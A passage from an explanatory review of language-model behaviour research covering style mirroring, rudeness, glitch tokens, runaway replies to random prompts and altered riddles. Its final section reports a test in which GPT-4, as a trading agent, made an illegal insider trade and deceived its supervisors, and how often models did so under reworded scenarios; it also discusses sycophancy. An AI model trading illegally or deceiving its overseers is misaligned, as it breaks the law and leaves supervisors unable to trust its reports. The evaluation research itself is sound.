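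The exception is proper nouns, which all eight chat models repeated more than the humans did in the everyday dialogues and the film scripts. In the everyday dialogues, the overlap in proper nouns was 0.015 for the humans, 0.020 for the largest base Gemma model and 0.067 for its chat version. In the radio interviews, the chat models still repeated more proper nouns than their base versions, but mostly no more than the humans. Training a model to address what the user asked would probably have this effect, since an answer to a question about Lisbon usually has to mention Lisbon.

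So prediction alone can produce a good deal of copying. It is less clear whether prediction also causes the copying that remains in chat models, because post-training could reward some kinds of matching and reduce others. The prompt also told every model to continue the conversation, so a chat model that followed it was imitating a hotel guest or a film character. It may copy less when it answers a user as the Assistant.

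### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied conversations in which the model did answer its own user. The conversations, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, come from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that ChatGPT users agreed to share. Blevins sampled about 2,500 to 5,000 of them in each of eight languages.

These conversations have no original human line to compare with the model's, so Blevins used a different measure. For a feature $t$, such as a particular noun or any negation,

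$$\text{convergence}=P(\text{reply has } t \mid \text{message has } t)-P(\text{reply has } t).$$

If 10% of all replies contain the word "recipe", but 54% of replies to messages containing "recipe" do, the score is 0.44. Unlike the length formula, this one depends on who is replying to whom, so it can also measure how far users copy ChatGPT. The table gives the English results, with two collections of human conversation for comparison.

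| Who is responding | Nouns | Function words | Negations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.442 | 0.068 | 0.213 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 | −0.005 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.104 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

Users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people converge towards each other, but ChatGPT converged about twice as much on function words and three times as much on nouns. Across all eight languages, it scored 95% to 213% higher than its users on function words and 214% to 330% higher on nouns. Neither ChatGPT's scores nor the users' changed consistently as conversations went on.

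The noun scores probably overstate the copying. Blevins used the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection, limited where possible to nouns with a synonym, so that a model could choose whether to repeat the user's word. But a useful answer to a programmer's question about a "function" can hardly avoid that word.

The other scores can also rise without any copying if the sample mixes different kinds of conversation. Suppose half the conversations are discussions, in which 80% of messages and 80% of replies contain a negation, and half are requests for code, in which 20% of each do. Suppose also that, within each half, replies are no more likely to contain a negation when the message does. Overall, 50% of replies contain a negation. But most messages with a negation come from the discussions, so 68% of the replies to them contain one. The convergence score is therefore 0.18, not far from ChatGPT's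 0.213.

This mixing would raise the users' scores too, so it doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT's were so much higher. But it weakens the comparison with the two human collections, which cover a narrower range of conversations than WildChat.

### The same request in two styles

Testing whether a model mirrors the user's style requires giving it the same question in the styles of different users, which neither study does. A tester can do this with perhaps 20 requests, writing each one both formally and as a hurried text message. The tester checks that both versions mean the same thing, runs each one several times, and compares the length, contractions and slang of the replies, looking for differences between the versions that exceed the variation among replies to the same version.

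If the hurried version gets more casual replies, the tester can add "Please answer in full, formal sentences" to both versions. The difference should disappear if the model was using the casual style to infer what the user wanted, because the instruction now states this explicitly. If some of the difference remains, the style of the prompt is probably affecting the reply directly.

### Arguments over parking spaces

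Copying matters more when the user is rude. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), published in the *Journal of Pragmatics*, Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University tested ChatGPT on five real parking disputes that people had filmed and put on YouTube. At each turn, they gave the model all the preceding human turns and asked for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker. They then compared its line with what that person had really said.

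Each turn received a rudeness score. It got two points for every conventional insult or threat, one for every insulting or negative word, and one if it said "you" to the target. An adjustment for length was then added, ranging from about −1.3 for a single word to 2.6 for 24 words. "Idiot!" gets three points before the adjustment and 1.7 after it, which is less than the 2.6 for 24 polite words that don't include "you".

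The humans were ruder than ChatGPT overall, by about half a point per turn, and swore more. ChatGPT used sarcasm and other indirect rudeness more often, in 27% of its turns compared with 9% of the humans'. When one driver threatened to smash a man's glasses into his face, the man swore at him. ChatGPT's reply mocked the driver as a "real tough guy". Earlier, the same man had answered a challenge with a string of obscenities. In ChatGPT's version, he said he was only pointing out the problem and that "it's called being considerate". The main results don't include a simple rate at which ChatGPT answered rudeness with rudeness.

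ChatGPT became ruder as the disputes went on, and eventually produced direct insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. It was sometimes ruder than the real speaker. For example, one woman had joined a dispute with "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?", but ChatGPT had her tell the man to get a grip. The average increase in rudeness was small, about one point every 12 to 15 turns, which is as much as a turn would gain from being about six words longer.

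Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the rudeness accumulating in a conversation can override a model's training to be polite. This is hard to establish from their prompt, which asked ChatGPT to predict what an angry stranger would say next. Nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself, and as an argument gets worse, accurate predictions of it will get ruder too. When asked to explain its choices, ChatGPT analysed the speakers as an observer, noting for example that one of them could either escalate or justify himself. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT would write abuse for a character, but weak evidence about how the Assistant treats an abusive user.

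Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes much further, claiming that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment did not test this. Euronews' *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (2026) reports the response of an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the conversations used GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and made its model more reliable in long conversations.

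### Abuse aimed at the model

Results differ when the user insults the model itself. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT's answers to impolite prompts were less engaged but not clearly rude. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that tried to get people to reflect on toxic comments they had posted. The user trolled or was hostile in 21% of the conversations, and the chatbots typically stayed calm, but this doesn't show how they would have responded without the task of encouraging reflection.

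*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models available in July 2026. Each conversation began with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over five turns, the user's messages went from neutral to frustrated to insulting, and then to sustained personal abuse. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other models classified the replies, and human coders checked a large share of them.

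By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had announced an unconditional end to the conversation or task in 24 of 48 cases, usually in a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." GPT-5.6 Sol did this 15 times, Qwen3 Max 13 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro 10 times. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 never did.

The four models that never ended the conversation differed widely in how often they kept working. Each Claude model said in all 48 of its final replies that it was still available, but Opus did any work on a task in only 8 of them and Fable in only 7. Fable also objected to the user's tone in 47. GPT-5.5 kept working in 38 cases and Grok 4.5 in 44.

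All eight models received the same messages, so these differences must come from the models or from hidden instructions that their providers may have added. Within each model, harsher wording or the longer run of abuse also had a large effect. None of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns ended the conversation, but 4 did at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. Guey and colleagues can't separate the two effects because the messages grew harsher as the abuse went on.

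They didn't record whether a model insulted the user back, so their results can't rule out that current models answer rudeness with rudeness, although withdrawing, setting limits and carrying on with the work are all quite unlike copying. One could test this directly by running the same conversations with a calm user and a rude one, and having people who see only the model's replies rate them for rudeness.

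### Rude prompts and correct answers

A rude prompt might also change how often a model is right, even if its replies stay polite. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five tones. Accuracy was 84.8% for very rude prompts, which began with lines like "Hey gofer, figure this out", and 80.8% for very polite ones. Press coverage included Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, which also reported the researchers' warnings about the small sample and the reliance on one model.

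On a 50-question test, four percentage points is two questions. Repeating the test reduces sampling noise, but it can't show whether another 50 questions would give the same result. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the original questions ten more times on GPT-4o. Very rude prompts scored 82.6% and very polite ones 82.2%, so the advantage of very rude prompts had almost vanished.

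The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU and added two extreme tones, flattery and threats. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
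| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

No tone was best for every model. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10. The original 50 questions were too easy to show an effect of tone on GPT-5-nano, which scored over 99% on them in every tone.

Tone may not have caused the larger drops, because the flattering prompts opened with about 30 words of praise while the neutral ones had no added text. Dobariya and Kumar didn't include a control with an irrelevant opening of the same length, such as a remark about the weather. They also used only a few openings for each tone, so one odd phrase could account for much of a tone's result.

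Other studies mostly found that rudeness makes answers slightly worse or has no effect, so users have little reason to expect it to help. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, but several of the differences were not statistically significant, and Gemini's scores were fairly stable. In a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, as described in the first *Mind Your Tone*, GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8% with the politest. The best and worst scores came from adjacent levels in the middle of the scale, so the differences were probably due more to the particular wordings than to politeness.

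### Copying the style or agreeing with the opinion

Style matching is also easy to confuse with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their opinions. A model can use a user's slang to tell them they are wrong, or endorse their mistake in formal prose unlike their own. Both behaviors may come from training on human approval, but they carry different risks. A sycophantic model gives users wrong answers, while Blevins and colleagues expect human-like matching to make users trust a model more, even when it is unreliable.

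A tester can distinguish copying the user's style from agreeing with the user's opinion by varying the style and opinion independently. For example, the user might ask whether the seasons happen because the Earth's distance from the Sun changes, a common misconception. The tester writes four versions of the message, one for each combination of formal or casual style and belief or doubt. The table gives invented results for two imaginary models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of replies in a casual style, and the second is the percentage that endorse the claim.

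| User's message | Model that copies style | Model that agrees with opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, believes the claim | 10 / 5 | 10 / 60 |
| Formal, doubts the claim | 10 / 5 | 10 / 5 |
| Casual, believes the claim | 80 / 5 | 10 / 60 |
| Casual, doubts the claim | 80 / 5 | 10 / 5 |

Testing only the first and last messages would be a mistake, because they differ in both style and opinion. If a model gave formal, wrong answers to the first and casual, correct answers to the last, the tester couldn't tell whether the style or the opinion had affected the accuracy of the answers.

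Two more messages, one formal and one casual, should ask the question without giving an opinion. If the casual one gets more wrong answers, the model may be guessing what someone who writes that way believes, or matching the quality of its answer to the quality of the writing. Either would be different from simple copying and from agreeing with a stated view.

The measure of style also has to be independent of whether the reply agrees with the user. Overlapping nouns don't indicate agreement, because a reply that firmly rejects the claim will still repeat "seasons", "distance" and "Sun". But if a user writes that distance doesn't cause the seasons, a reply that agrees will often contain "doesn't" or "isn't" too. Some of ChatGPT's high score for negations in WildChat may therefore reflect agreement with its users rather than imitation of their style. Contractions, slang and sentence length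 are safer measures, because a model can use them whether it agrees or not.

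## Testing inputs unlike the training text

Chat models given gibberish don't seem to simply copy it, at least at the start of a reply. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sent twelve models strings of characters from unrelated scripts. The replies they published went badly wrong, but most open with readable prose that correctly describes the input as garbled, encoded or mixed.

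The problem usually appears later, when the model does not end its reply. The September 2026 study estimates how often a random string leads to a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words.

### Drawing a random prompt

A percentage of random prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how "random" is defined. The researchers' program, RARETRAP, uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. In the tests that all twelve models shared, the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Each token in this vocabulary has an embedding, so the vocabulary forms a cloud of points. The program picks 40 points in the cloud and takes the token nearest to each.

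To do this, it first draws a list $\mathbf z$ of 200 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For position $\ell$ in the prompt, it then computes the point

$$\mathbf e_\ell(\mathbf z)=\boldsymbol\mu+\mathbf C^{1/2}\,\mathbf Q\,\mathbf R_\ell\,\mathbf z .$$

Here $\mathbf R_\ell$ rotates the list differently for each position, and $\mathbf Q$ turns the 200 numbers into a point with as many coordinates as an embedding. The matrix $\mathbf C^{1/2}$ stretches the result along the directions in which real embeddings vary most, and $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average embedding. The program fixes $\mathbf Q$ and the rotations once, so a given $\mathbf z$ always produces the same 40 tokens. It joins these tokens into text and sends the text to the model under test, whose own tokenizer may split the text into different tokens.

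Nothing in the formula makes neighbouring tokens fit together, so the prompts carry no clear request.

### Reaching replies that are too rare to sample

The researchers first sent 200 prompts to each open model. If at least 20 of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, they reported the share that did and stopped. Otherwise they extended the sample to 1,000 and used subset simulation, a method engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of failure.

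For Qwen3-14B, the longest 100 of the first 1,000 replies had at least 330 tokens. The program kept the 100 lists of random numbers behind those replies and made a series of nine small random changes to each. If a change took the reply below 330 tokens, the program counted the previous prompt again instead. This produced a second set of 1,000, all with replies of at least 330 tokens. The longest tenth of that set had at least 562 tokens, and the program used them to build a third set in the same way. In the third set, 394 of the 1,000 replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

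$$0.1\times0.1\times\frac{394}{1000}=0.00394,$$

or about 0.4%. Each factor of 0.1 is the share that passed one of the intermediate thresholds.

The method saves more work when the event is rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the limit on about 0.03% of prompts, so 3,700 independent prompts would have produced about one such reply. With the same number of prompts, RARETRAP produced a final set of 1,000 replies, 335 of which reached the limit. Those replies aren't independent, because many come from slight variations of the same earlier prompt, so the estimate is less precise than one based on the same number of independent replies.

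In four cases where the researchers could also sample directly, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Single runs seem less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 0.76%. The true rate cannot rise, because any reply that reaches the higher limit must also pass the lower one, so an error by a factor of two is quite possible.

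### How often the replies failed to end

The table gives the estimated share of prompts that produced at least 20,000 tokens, counting any written reasoning. The middle column uses the shared surrogate. For the last column, the researchers drew the prompts from the tested model's own embeddings.

| Model | Shared surrogate | Own embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
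| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.1% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.03% | not tested |

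Phi-4-reasoning gave such a reply to all 200 prompts, which is consistent with any true rate above about 98%. Training a model to reason at length may make these replies more common, since the three models with the highest rates all reason before answering. But Mistral 7B has the fourth-highest rate without reasoning first, and Qwen3-14B has one of the lowest even though it does reason.

Many replies were short. Half of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to the shared prompts had fewer than about 330 tokens, and half of Nemotron Nano's had fewer than about 390. A tester who sent GPT-OSS-20B ten of these strings would have an 83% chance of seeing no runaway reply.

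The two columns show that the result depends strongly on which random prompts the tester draws. Nemotron Nano's rate went from under 1% to over half with no change to the model. Neither source of prompts was consistently worse, since Mistral and OLMo failed more often on the shared ones. Prompt length also matters, since doubling it to 80 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's rate on the shared surrogate from 0.39% to 0.09%. Comparing open models within the middle column is reasonable because they all received prompts from the same distribution. But as Eshra and colleagues stress, no figure in the table is a rate for ordinary use, because the prompts people write aren't random samples from a distribution of embeddings.

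The results for the two commercial models require further caution. The researchers used greedy decoding for the open models but the providers' default sampling for these two, so chance also affected their replies. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the researchers counted a blocked prompt as a short reply, the rate among prompts that got through was about 0.12% (the unrounded 0.0335% divided by 0.27), or roughly four times the figure in the table. That would still be one of the lowest rates, but the filter would partly explain why the table's figure is so low.

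### Replies that recognise the problem and continue

The published examples suggest that these models often identify the input correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B spent about 1,600 tokens trying to identify the characters, wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, and then produced another 18,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Wait, I'm stuck" and repeated nearly the same passage until it reached the limit. Nemotron Nano concluded that it should ask for clarification, but then reasoned that the user might still expect an answer and analysed possible file encodings for 19,500 tokens.

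Qwen3.5-9B drafted a polite request for clarification and labelled it final. It then revised the request to make it more concise, labelled the new version final, and kept repeating these steps. In another reply, it checked whether to mention that it could write stories, then poems, and later "dragon", "phoenix" and parts of the body, going through more than 370 items in the same sentence.

Other replies drifted away from the input. Mistral 7B wrote both sides of an invented conversation about the history of the United States. OLMo 3 7B described the string as encoded text, repeated one Korean syllable from it thousands of times, then switched to a lion emoji and repeated that until it reached the output limit. The researchers chose these examples to show the variety of replies, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

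A reply ends only when the software picks the end marker, and a sentence such as "I need to stop here" makes that marker more likely only if training has linked the two. Each repetition also gives the network a clearer pattern to continue. Greedy decoding probably makes this worse because it leaves out the random variation that might break a loop. So the openings fit the explanation that the model writes as a helpful character, but the loops look like a failure of the network and are poor evidence of a goal, since the text often includes a stated intention to do something else.

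Length alone would miss some of these failures. The study also used a repetition score,

$$r_{\text{rep}}=1-D_2\,D_3\,D_4 ,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of runs of $n$ consecutive tokens that are distinct. Ten copies of a single token contain nine runs of two, eight of three and seven of four, with only one distinct run of each length. The score is therefore 1 − 1/(9 × 8 × 7), or 0.998. One reply from GPT-OSS-20B scored over 0.99 after only 636 tokens, because its reasoning had repeated the word "Short" over and over. It then recovered and asked the user what the message meant.

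Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did something similar on a larger scale, producing over 14,000 tokens of mostly repetitive reasoning before a brief, sensible request for clarification. A user who saw only the final answer would have noticed nothing unusual except the long wait.

### Tokens that training left out

Models fail on some unreadable inputs because they contain a glitch token, which is a token that almost never appeared in the training text. The usual way to build a vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Developers often take this sample from a different collection than the training text, or reuse another developer's tokenizer. If a string is frequent in the sample but missing from the training text, it gets its own token, but the model never learns how to process it.

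*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document that illustrated the maximum length of Java names by repeating a long run of Latin filler text. Merging shorter tokens into longer ones also leaves fragments behind. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for the username " TheNitromeFan" and another for " TheNitrome", which the tokenizer created as a step toward the full name and rarely uses.

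*SolidGoldMagikarp II* describes how Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023. While grouping the embeddings of GPT-2 and a similar model, they noticed odd strings among the tokens closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, by the same two researchers (Rumbelow is listed as Cooper), reports that these tokens made GPT-3 fail in previously undocumented ways, including insulting Watkins. Many of them also made it give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, perhaps because several next tokens had nearly equal scores and tiny numerical differences determined which one was chosen.

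Some of the strings were usernames. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces several to a Reddit forum whose members count upward in whole numbers. One prolific member was davidjl123, and the tokenizer had a single token for " davidjl". Willison recorded on his blog that when GPT-4 was asked to repeat that string with its leading space, it wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

The failure seems to begin before post-training. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that anomalous tokens produced similar odd behaviour in a GPT-3 base model and in the instruction-following versions made from it. The match was close enough to identify which base model some of the versions came from. This counts against explaining the failure as something the Assistant character chose to do.

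### Finding glitch tokens

A tester with access to the model's parameters can start by looking for unusually short embeddings, which suggest that their tokens were missing from the training text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every training step. Training counteracts this for tokens that occur in the text, but the embeddings of missing tokens shrink towards zero.

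Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and then direction is a better guide than length. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens that they know to be unused, which gives a reference $\mathbf u$. For each token with embedding $\mathbf E_i$, they compute

$$d_i = 1-\frac{\mathbf E_i\cdot\mathbf u}{\|\mathbf E_i\|\,\|\mathbf u\|}.$$

A value near 0 means that the token's embedding points in almost the same direction as those of unused tokens.

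They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that make repeating a token the obvious continuation. They counted a token as confirmed to be under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. To check how many such tokens they missed by testing only 2%, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of an OLMo model and confirmed 191, 175 of which were in the top 2%. Across the models they studied, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built another detector that looks for clusters of embeddings.

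A tester without access to a model's parameters can ask it to repeat a string and output nothing else. Willison (2025) reports results of this test on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression. The leading space is necessary because the same letters without it usually become different tokens.

Glitch tokens may also account for some of the RARETRAP loops. In one loop, Phi-4-reasoning repeated a sentence containing "ForCanBeConverted" for nearly 20,000 tokens, and Land and Bartolo list " ForCanBeConverted" as under-trained in several other models. The way RARETRAP draws prompts could favour such tokens. When embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, the average squared distance from the centre is only about a twentieth as large for the points RARETRAP draws as for real embeddings. The tokens nearest to those points will therefore tend to be those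 close to the centre, which in GPT-2 included many glitch tokens. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Repairing them from outside

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider definition, which counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary qualifies. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 22,026 tokens, of which 11,733 fail the repetition test. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The model probably knows most of the tokens on the longer list imperfectly, and models often miscount letters anyway.

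Such failures can still mislead a user. In one example, a model describes a game about building forts when the user asks about "fortawesome", an icon library. It describes the library correctly when the user adds a space after "fort". Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

The space helps because it makes the tokenizer choose different tokens. The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the bad token, so that the model receives the token's parts instead. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones, because longer words are built from the same merges. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and Qwen3.8-27B then failed the tests on that word.

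GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the bad token. For each glitch token, it searches for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes, then tests up to eight of them with twelve short tasks. It scores each sequence by

$$U=\frac{\text{tasks fixed}}{12}-2\times\frac{\text{tasks broken}}{\text{tasks passed before}}-0.02\times\frac{\text{tokens added}}{8}.$$

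Suppose the model originally passed five of the twelve tasks. A sequence that fixes six of the other seven, breaks one of the five and adds two tokens scores 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.005, or 0.095, which is above the minimum of 0.05. If the sequence also passes three basic checks, has the highest score and then passes four further tasks, the program stores it as a replacement for the glitch token. When the glitch token occurs in a prompt, the program swaps in the stored sequence before the prompt reaches the model.

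On ten models, this method fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. It broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. The final tests used new wording but measured the same three skills that guided the search. On other tasks with glitch tokens in the input, such as answering questions and copying text, average accuracy rose from 45% to 68%, so much of the problem remained.

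### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

This kind of repair works only if a model can read a word split into unusual pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting ordinary text at random places or into single characters. Chat models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance with random cuts and up to 90.8% with single characters, although they had not trained on text split this way.

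Post-training accounted for much of this robustness. Base models also recovered the meaning, but they seemed to treat the odd pieces as spelling mistakes, imitated them and drifted into nonsense, while chat models kept writing fluently. A base model is therefore more likely to respond to gibberish with more gibberish, as expected of a network that continues whatever text it receives. Training it to write as the Assistant largely suppresses this tendency.

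An input can therefore differ greatly from the training text and cause little trouble. A sequence of tokens that never occurred in training may still clearly represent a familiar word, while a single glitch token can cause trouble because the network has not learned a meaning for it.

### Riddles with one detail changed

Readable text can be harder for a model to answer correctly when the text closely resembles something common. In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident that kills the father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the text is changed to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, which removes the puzzle, a model that still answers "his mother" is answering the familiar version instead of the one it was given.

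McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured a similar effect in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages encoded by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The model decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13% of the unlikely ones. The decoding procedure is the same for both, so a program that followed it would have done equally well on each.

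Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could happen. It is an illustration, since a network need not calculate this way. Let $m$ be a possible message and $c$ the coded text. Then

$$P(m\mid c)\propto P(c\mid m)\,P(m).$$

Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the evidence from the letters favours the true message over a similar, more common one by 20 to 1, but the common one is 50 times likelier as English. The odds are then 50 to 20 in favour of the wrong message. If the model works letter by letter and the evidence strengthens to 1,000 to 1, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of the right one. In a riddle with a changed detail, that detail corresponds to the coded text, and the familiar story creates the strong expectation.

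If this explanation is right, written reasoning should reduce such errors but may not eliminate them. In a 2024 follow-up on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, McCoy and colleagues found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But o1 still did better on likely content and used fewer reasoning tokens for it. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that changing a phrase in elementary-school problems could cut performance by 60%, even in o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

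In results from 2026, most models got the car-wash question wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably got it right when given an instruction that structured its reasoning, but not when that instruction was inside a longer product prompt. Reasoning can help a model use the unusual detail, but the rest of the prompt can affect whether it does.

A model may fail an altered riddle because it resembles the familiar original or because the model can't do the reasoning. A tester can distinguish these causes with three questions: the original riddle, the altered one, and one with the altered riddle's logic but a new story. Suppose a model answers them correctly in 95%, 40% and 90% of runs, respectively. It can evidently do the reasoning, so resemblance to the original probably caused the errors on the altered riddle. If the scores were 95%, 40% and 40%, the altered riddle's logic would be hard for the model,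 and the 95% might reflect a memorised answer.

### Classing the replies

The tester should save each full reply with its token count and the reason it ended, which may be the end marker, a length limit or a filter. Blocked prompts should be counted separately, because the model may have written nothing. The tester should also check the input for readable fragments. One of the RARETRAP strings contained "sexkontakte", German for "sexual contacts", and GPT-OSS-20B produced long, conflicting reasoning about its content policy before refusing. That refusal was a response to one word, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats gibberish.

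The tester can then sort the replies into five classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Says that the input is unclear and asks what the user meant | A helpful character, or a trained rule for unclear input |
| Copy of the input | Mostly reproduces the string or extends it in the same form | Continuing the text |
| Invented task | Answers a request that the input doesn't contain | A guess at a likely request, or a failed reading |
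| Loop | Repeats a phrase, a symbol or a sentence frame without making progress | A failure of the network |
| Answer to the familiar version | Gives the usual answer and ignores the changed detail | A strong expectation outweighing the input |

The last class applies only to readable inputs that resemble something common, and a correct answer to an altered riddle counts as a success. Some replies fit two classes, such as one that repeats itself for thousands of tokens and then sensibly asks for clarification. It is best to classify the visible answer and separately record whether a loop occurred anywhere, including in the reasoning. If a provider hides the reasoning, the main sign of a loop there is an unusually high token count.

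If the model seems to misread a particular string, the tester can add a space inside it or change the case of a letter and try again. If the new reply suddenly makes sense, this suggests that the original string contained a glitch token. For unreadable text, testing several kinds of string is better than testing one kind many times, and the results for random characters, faulty file conversions and fragments of code should be kept separate. If 100 different strings of one kind produce no loops, the true rate of loops for that kind could still be as high as 3%.

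## Rewording scenarios that test for harmful behaviour

Tests of a model's conduct usually place it in a written scenario and count how often it lies, breaks a rule or causes harm. In one of the best-known examples, designed by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, the model works as a trading agent for a company at risk of bankruptcy, and a coworker passes on inside information about a share price. Trading on this information would be illegal. The researchers found that GPT-4, when under pressure, would make the trade and then deceive its supervisors.

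A scenario contains many details that could have been different, such as the names, the figures and the phrasing of the emails. Running it a thousand times gives a precise rate of illegal trades only for that text, so the rate may not reflect the model's character.

### Thirty-six versions of an insider-trading test

In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) measured how much such details matter. They wrote 36 versions of the scenario. Some changed only the name of the AI agent, its manager, the company or the stock. Others changed the punctuation, layout or sentence structure, and some were complete rewrites. They ran every version 300 times at temperature 0.7 on seven models.

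Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B almost never made the trade under any wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the highest and lowest rates differed by 70 to 88 percentage points. The seventh model, Qwen3-235B, also made the trade in many runs, and its rate changed significantly with wording and formatting.

How often Llama broke the law depended heavily on the name of the company it was trading for. It did so in 77% of runs for WhiteStone Inc, 53% for Granite Capital, 43% for Meridian Partners and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most 3 points, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap between the lowest and highest rates.

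The name raised the rate of making the trade from 43% to 88%, which multiplied the odds by about ten, from 0.75 to 1 to about 7.3 to 1. The same tenfold increase in odds would raise a model's rate from 0.1% to only about 1%. The near-zero rates of the Claude and GPT models therefore don't prove that wording has no effect on them. Their tendency to refuse may be so strong that none of the 36 versions came close to reversing the choice, which would still be reassuring.

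### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

The company name changes are good evidence of prompt sensitivity because they don't alter any facts about the trade. The complete rewrites are weaker evidence. The table compares one of these rewrites with the original.

| Detail | Original | Rewrite | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tip | "A reliable source" | "A contact" | Makes the tip less certain |
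| Event | A surprise merger announcement | The company will announce a major acquisition | A buyer's shares often don't rise on such news |
| Timing | Coming, with no date | Tomorrow | Makes the decision more urgent |
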